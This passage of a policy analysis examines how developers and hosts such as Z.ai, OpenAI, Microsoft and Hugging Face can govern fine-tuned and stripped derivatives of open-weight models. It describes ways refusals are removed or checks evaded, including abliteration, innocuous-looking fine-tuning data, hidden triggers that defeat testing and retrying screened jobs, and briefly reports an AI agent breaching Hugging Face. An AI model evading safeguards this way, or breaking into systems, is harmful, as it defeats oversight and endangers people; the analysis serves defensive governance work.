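Casper and colleagues, writing in early 2026, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The full test is expensive, but a small developer could afford to remove the model's refusals and repeat the existing safety tests, which would reveal more than testing the release version does.

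### Staged access

A developer can also open access gradually and watch what happens before it publishes the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026, two weeks before the weights were due. It delayed the weights because of the model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

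According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access through its own service, and finally published the weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

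During those two weeks Z.ai could still choose its users, watch what they did and change the model, control that it was about to give up. It also had time to help defenders. It published a record of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reports that it offered to scan the code of other open-source projects for their maintainers. Time to help defenders is probably the best argument for a delay, because a flaw fixed before the release stays fixed whatever people later do to the model.

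That control ended when Z.ai released the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release to 28 August, while *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology firm noze dates it to 25 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times, and independent developers had published compressed copies. Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people would modify the model. Anthropic later tested the model and found its refusals easy to remove, which suggests that two weeks of extra safety work had not made them durable.

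Some people in the industry doubted that any delay would be enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own reason for the delay supports part of his point.

Casper and colleagues discuss another intermediate step, in which the developer lets people fine-tune the model on its own service before publishing it. They suggest that the developer should not block harmful training data, because the purpose is to see how people would misuse the model. They expect malicious users to have little reason to disguise their data if the developer isn't screening it. But a criminal who knows that the weights will soon be public can simply wait for the release and leave no record.

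Other designs would keep the developer involved permanently. The developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without it. But attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth makes the model slower. The developer could also encrypt the whole model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has prepared, but this is further from practical use. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

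### Licence terms

A licence sets conditions on people the developer can't physically stop. GLM-5.3's licence sets very few. According to noze, it follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and expressly allows fine-tuning and derivatives. It adds one condition, which requires companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if they sell access to models, including fine-tuning, and their group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months.

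It makes sense to put this condition on the largest cloud companies, because they serve many modifiers, have a lot to lose from a lawsuit and are easy to find. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could require a cloud company to test its customers' derivatives. But the condition doesn't apply to the software firm, the anonymous uploader or anyone else who downloads the file directly. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with a plain MIT licence, which people had downloaded almost five times as often as the larger one by 2 September.

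A stricter licence could forbid people to remove the model's refusals, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn of the breach, show that the derivative came from its model, and find someone to sue or a host willing to take the file down. A licence gives the developer no feedback about breaches, and its terms often disappear from the records as people build on one another's derivatives.

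Technical methods can help prove which model a derivative came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two sets of weights were trained independently, and watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer puts into the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such methods with some effort. Even a perfect test would only identify the parent model, and the developer would still have to find the person who modified it.

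A ban on removing refusals is therefore most useful against companies that the developer can identify and locate. It might have made the software firm more careful, but the uploader would ignore it.

### Safeguards on the developer's own fine-tuning service

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers, the developer can intervene when the data arrives, when training ends, while the customer uses the model, and when something goes wrong.

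Screening the training data can stop a customer who uploads openly harmful examples. It is much less effective against examples that look innocent, such as the ten that Qi and colleagues used to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem for fine-tuning services. Screening also doesn't test the resulting model, which is what matters.

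The developer should therefore test each derivative before serving it. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model comply with a proportion p of harmful requests about fraud. If the developer tries n such requests, chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each request has a 1% chance of revealing a problem, 300 requests have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. A developer can run a test of that size automatically and already has the original model's answers for comparison. If the software firm had used a service that ran this test, the test would probably have caught its mistake, even if the firm knew nothing about refusals.

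The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make. If a derivative misbehaves only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, p is close to zero for ordinary requests, and the developer could try thousands without finding the misbehavior. The developer would also miss a model that misbehaves only on coding tasks if the test included none.

Monitoring partly addresses this problem, because anyone who wants to exploit a hidden trigger eventually has to type it. The developer can then see the harmful answer, and a filter outside the model can block it. Both measures can work even if fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. But a customer can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, and a developer that has promised its customers privacy may not be able to read their conversations.

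The developer can also withdraw a fine-tuned model that it hosts, but not one that has been downloaded. OpenAI routinely does this when it retires a model. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. It normally gives customers months of notice but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. Withdrawal can't undo what a customer has already done with the model's answers, so its value depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem.

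These safeguards all have gaps, but different ones, and a customer who tries to get past all four safeguards must use an account that the developer can trace and close.

### OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, cut off inactive customers on 2 July, and will block all new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

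*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email to customers explaining the decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". It did not present the closure as a safety measure.

Google and Anthropic had not followed when Sawers wrote in May 2026, and business customers could still fine-tune their models through cloud services.

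How the closure affects safety depends on where the customers go. A bank that replaces its fine-tuned chatbot with a carefully written prompt keeps the refusals the developer trained, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A bank that moves to an open-weight model can fine-tune as before, but no developer will screen its data or test the result. Sawers quotes two industry figures who think that most companies have already turned to prompts and other tools around the model. If they are right, the first case is more common. Tessl, which published the article, sells such tools, so it has an interest in the claim.

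The closure does little to stop criminals, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one, and doing so leaves less evidence than uploading harmful data to OpenAI under an account. It mostly removes the risk of customers accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, which the developer could have reduced by testing every fine-tuned model.

Those customers do lose something, but the loss is limited. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired it. Another expected six months' notice of any shutdown, but OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. A customer who fine-tunes that model on the last permitted day will normally have eight days to use the result. Customers can move to a newer model, but they will have to rebuild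 and retest their products.

Researchers will find access to OpenAI's fine-tuning harder to replace. Much of the evidence about how fine-tuning affects safety behaviour comes from outsiders who fine-tuned OpenAI's models, including the work on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After the shutdown, other teams won't be able to repeat those experiments on the same models. They can study open-weight models instead, but results differ between models, so OpenAI's customers and regulators will know less about its newer ones. OpenAI could avoid most of this loss by keeping fine-tuning open to a small group of approved researchers, much as Z.ai gave its security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

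## What hosts can enforce

Customers who leave OpenAI's fine-tuning service will mostly move to another company's machines. Few people who modify models own enough hardware to train a large one, and most rely on somebody else's website to share their models. The companies that provide the hardware and websites can set conditions, but what they can enforce depends on which service they provide.

| Host | What it can see | What it can do | What it can't reach |
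|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud that runs fine-tuning jobs | The customer's account, the training data and the finished model | Reject the data, test the model, refuse to deploy it | Training that happens anywhere else |
| Service that runs modified models | Prompts and answers | Filter both, cut off a customer, shut the model down | Copies that run anywhere else |
| Platform that distributes weights | The file, its description and the number of downloads | Remove the file, restrict downloads, suspend the uploader | Whatever people do after downloading |

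### Clouds that run fine-tuning jobs

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products, checks a fine-tuning job twice. According to a March 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation, the platform automatically screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the categories of harmful content, such as violence or self-harm, and pays nothing for the failed job. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

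The message helps a bank that has left abusive emails in its data by mistake. It also helps someone trying to get harmful data past the screen, because they learn what to disguise and can try again for free. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass. A host can reduce this risk by counting an account's failed jobs.

Testing the finished model is more important than screening the training data, since harmless data can pass any screen and still weaken refusals. Microsoft can act on the test results as long as it keeps the weights. On its serverless service, where Microsoft manages the machines, customers can use or delete a fine-tuned model but can't download it. Amazon Bedrock likewise runs customers' fine-tuned versions of Claude on Amazon's machines.

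Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, works with open-weight models and lets customers download the weights they have trained, so any check has to happen before the download. Someone Tinker turns away can also rent computing time and train the same model, and the company renting out the machines normally doesn't inspect the data or the result. Checks on fine-tuning jobs are therefore much stronger for closed models, which customers can't take elsewhere.

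### Microsoft's extended support for GPT-4o

A licensed host can keep offering fine-tuning after the developer has decided to stop. In February 2026, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and gave others until 31 March to become customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, predicted that Microsoft would be the only provider of this training from April.

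Under the schedule in the post, Microsoft will end fine-tuning of GPT-4o no earlier than the end of September 2026 and shut down the fine-tuned models on 31 March 2027. OpenAI will shut down its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, 11 weeks earlier. Microsoft's customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until the company retires the base model, and can run their fine-tuned models for another year after that.

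Microsoft reports that hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models, a small number compared with the 18,000 organisations using its Azure OpenAI service at the end of 2023. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that fewer customers now need fine-tuning.

The extension probably helps safety in the short run, because Microsoft checks both the data and the model. But OpenAI has little reason to keep correcting a model it no longer serves. Microsoft can filter a derivative or shut it down, but it did not train the model to refuse harmful requests and may be less able to repair those refusals. Keeping the old model in use also gives people more time to find new ways around its safeguards.

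### Services that run modified models

A company that hosts a modified model can put controls around it without knowing how it was trained. If the airline's help page used such a host, the visitor's request for a scam email and the model's reply would both pass through the host's machines.

Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, a training exercise for developers, has the learner set up a filter and then ask a model to help plan a getaway from a bank robbery. The filter should block the request however the model has been fine-tuned. But the learner controls the filter in this exercise. If a host left filters entirely to its customers, a fraudster would control both the filter and the model, so the host should set a minimum level of filtering that no customer can lower.

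A serving host can also add a watermark or other label to show that text or an image came from AI. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs open weights on their own machine can leave such labels out.

These controls depend on an honest host. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers someone who fine-tunes an image model on illegal material and sells access to the result while claiming it is the original model. Customers and regulators see only the images, so they need a way to identify the model from them.

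### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face can enforce less than a cloud company can because its users do most of their work with a model after downloading it. It also has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to" disrupt or damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend or close accounts. The policy version captured in August 2026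 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* is dated April 2025.

Anyone can report a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence, but the discussion may also draw attention to a dangerous file before anyone removes it.

The platform also has automatic scans. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a partner company called Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. These scans protect the downloader's computer, but a model that writes ransomware on request could pass them because it need not contain any ransomware.

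Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call AI models one of the trickiest challenges platforms have faced, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator has to judge a model partly by what people might ask it to do, rather than just by looking at it, as with a photograph.

### How Hugging Face applies the policy

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", as Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November. In May, the American public radio station WYSU (2026) had put the number at over 6,000, about ten times as many as in 2024.

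Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. It builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Abliteration needs no fine-tuning job, so a cloud provider's checks on training data would not detect it.

Only about one in 450 models on the site was tagged. The count relies on uploaders' own labels, so it misses stripped models without a label and may include some that don't work as claimed.

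In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Several models that other people had advertised for attacks also stayed up. One of these, its makers claim, produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and not the others.

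The policy's wording is one possible explanation, since someone who strips out every refusal has not necessarily designed the model for break-ins, even if it will help with one. But the wording can't explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed up. A rule that depends on the advertised purpose is also easy to evade, because the uploader can change the description without changing the weights. In STAMP terms, the description is a poor measuring channel. Hugging Face could instead run a fixed set of harmful requests on the most downloaded stripped models and use the answers to decide which to remove or restrict.

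Hugging Face has had similar trouble with image models. In July 2025, a reporter for Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes of real people. It removed some, left others up and did not ban the prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). This suggests that the company acts on specific complaints more than it looks for violations itself.

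The code-sharing site GitHub has a more developed procedure for security tools that both attackers and defenders use. When it restricts such material, GitHub tries to contact the project's owner, keeps the restriction temporary where feasible and allows an appeal. It also recommends that owners clearly label potentially harmful research. Hugging Face could also notify owners and allow appeals. Temporary restrictions would work less well there, because people can keep using a model stripped of its safeguards for new attacks.

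### The dispute over stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's report. Nobody has published figures that would settle this, and Weidmann has an obvious interest in the answer. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who criticises the free distribution of models modified this way, agrees that they help security professionals investigate flaws.

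When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help analysing the malware. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. This is good evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for hosting stripped models, because Axios describes GLM-5.2 only as a recently released open-weight model, not as a version with its refusals removed.

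Critics worry about how many people can get models with their safeguards removed. Woodward accepts that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but he sees offering the finished product to everyone as different. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, complains that near-frontier ability is now available to anyone, whatever they intend. He also has a financial interest, since his company sells protection against cyberattacks. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, since nobody can control a model after its release.

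Arditi is torn and would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only the developer can adjust and models with almost no limits. For example, a model could help analyse malware but still refuse to help with nerve agents. This would meet much of the defenders' need, and a host could reasonably favour such models over ones that comply with everything.

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the platform will stay open to models from every builder. Nvidia benefits from a large catalogue because many people use its chips to run open-weight models. It could also easily afford to test the riskiest files in that catalogue.

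### Whether use restrictions reach derivatives

Some developers release their weights under terms that restrict harmful use. A host could try to apply those terms to every derivative, but it would first have to know which terms apply. Xu and colleagues tested whether the public record is good enough to determine this, using a snapshot of all 2,142,823 public model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025.

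A program searched each model's licence for language that restricts harmful uses, such as a prohibition near a mention of malware or surveillance. Xu and colleagues tested the program on 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled. It flagged 91% of the licences that had such restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them.

The record does not always show which terms apply to a descendant of a restricted model. If the descendant or one of its ancestors has no recognisable licence, nobody can tell what the missing licence required. The terms can also be unclear when someone merges a restricted model with an unrestricted one and leaves the conflict between their terms unresolved.

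Let D(h) be the share of models h steps below the original for which the record is good enough. The governance horizon is the first step at which that share is 20% or less:

H = min{h : D(h) ≤ 0.2}.

Xu and colleagues found a horizon of seven steps. The horizon was still seven with a stricter cut-off of 10%, and it was six with a cut-off of 30%. At 40% it was one step, because the record was good enough for only 38% of direct derivatives.

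The single-step result matters more in practice because hardly anyone uses a model seven steps down. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that just 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models two or more derivations from an original. People are more likely to use direct derivatives, and the record for those is already poor.

Licences also tend to loosen from parent model to child. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the example of models released under the MIT licence, which allows nearly everything, even though their parents' licences forbid commercial use. In Xu and colleagues' data, 6.6% of merged models whose parents had conflicting licences were permissively licensed, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents all had restrictive licences. The difference is small, and the models' ages might explain part of it.

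Xu and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the platform filled in missing licences. Under one kind of rule, a model with no licence inherits its ancestors' terms, if they have any. Under mandatory declaration, a model with no ancestor to inherit from counts as restricted by default. The table gives the average horizon in steps, or a range where the results varied widely.

| Share of missing licences the platform acts on | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
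|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 75% | between 7 and over 30 | 19.8 |

Licence inheritance does little until the platform acts on nearly every licensing gap, because many models have no ancestor with a usable licence. Mandatory declaration helps even when the platform acts on fewer gaps, but partly because any default counts as a clear record. That record is wrong if, for example, a hobbyist meant to allow every use and forgot to say so. Mandatory declaration would still be a sensible rule, because uploaders who dislike the default can state their own terms.

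Even with better records, many models would have no restrictions for hosts to enforce, because their developers never set any. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, about 21% came with a custom licence or separate policy that limits use. They argue that the widely used Apache 2.0 licence does not legally allow such limits on later users. An anonymous uploader could also copy a developer's restrictions word for word onto a model that refuses no requests.

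### Tracing a derivative to its source

A model's weights usually contain evidence of where it came from, so a host doesn't have to rely on what the uploader says. This matters on Hugging Face, where more than 60% of models have no documented parent, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (2026).

Fine-tuning tends to change each weight only slightly. Suppose the original weights are w₀, and the change d is a hundredth as long as w₀ and perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the original and the derivative w₀ + d is then

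1/√(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995.

When separate teams train two models from different random starting points, the cosine similarity between the models is normally near zero, so it is easy to tell when two models are related.

*modelDNA* describes a tool that compares samples instead of whole files. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, which is about 1% to 2% of the file if each weight takes two bytes. It samples corresponding positions in every model, so that any two fingerprints are comparable. For a merged model with fingerprint f, it looks for the shares aᵢ of the candidate parents' fingerprints fᵢ that minimise

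‖f − Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ‖².

If the best shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the merge probably combined two models in roughly those proportions. Published methods of this kind can still work after a model has been fine-tuned, merged or compressed. Some also work when someone has tried to disguise the model by rearranging its weights without changing what it does.

*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match. On a platform with 2.9 million models, a test that wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated models to a given parent would produce about 2,900 false accusations. A host should therefore investigate a match before removing anything.

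A similarity score also can't show which of two models came first, since it is the same in both directions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes to infer the direction from how fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood a model gives to text. One intended use is to check the work of an outside company hired to fine-tune a particular model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) develops fingerprints to fill in missing records. It also lists combinations of licences that conflict, such as when a model's licence bans derivatives but a derivative is released under different terms.

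For safety, the best use of a family tree may be to send warnings. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* cites evidence that adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave, work better against a fine-tuned model if the attacker developed them on its parent rather than on an unrelated model. If a developer announced that a model was vulnerable to such prompts, Hugging Face could use the tree to find the affected derivatives and notify their uploaders. Nobody at the clinic was following the developer's announcements, so the clinic would have a better chance of hearing the warning if it had shared its model on Hugging Face.

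A host can't identify dangerous derivatives from the tree. The software firm's customer-service model and the uploader's stripped one have the same parent, so the host could distinguish them only by testing their answers.

### Restricted downloads and copied files

A platform can also control who downloads a model. Some models on Hugging Face are gated, meaning users must accept conditions before they get the files. Stokel-Walker found a gate on one of the stripped versions of GLM-5.3. A gate offers little protection if the person who removed the safeguards also sets the conditions. It can also make oversight harder, since Xu and colleagues had to leave access-restricted models out of their survey.

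An identity check by the host would do more. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank CFG, suggests that in high-stakes fields some future models might be released only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are. It acknowledges that adapting this approach to AI would need careful new design. A check would discourage criminals who don't want to give their names, while security researchers could still get the models they need. But if one approved user leaked the file, anyone could get the model without being checked.

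People have already copied models on a large scale to get around a ban. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The notice was fair to uploaders with a legitimate purpose, but it also gave the archivists time to copy the models. For the most dangerous files, a host should block downloads first and hear appeals afterwards.

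Hosts could also share lists of what they have removed. The simplest list would contain a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. A hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Weight fingerprints would catch many altered copies if the host receiving the list agreed to check for matches.

If someone sells access to a copied model but keeps the file private, investigators can't read its weights and have to look for signs of its origin in the answers or images it produces. *Provenance Signatures* warns that fine-tuning may remove the marks that identify the original. Investigators can't use either method while the Model file and its answers stay on a private computer.
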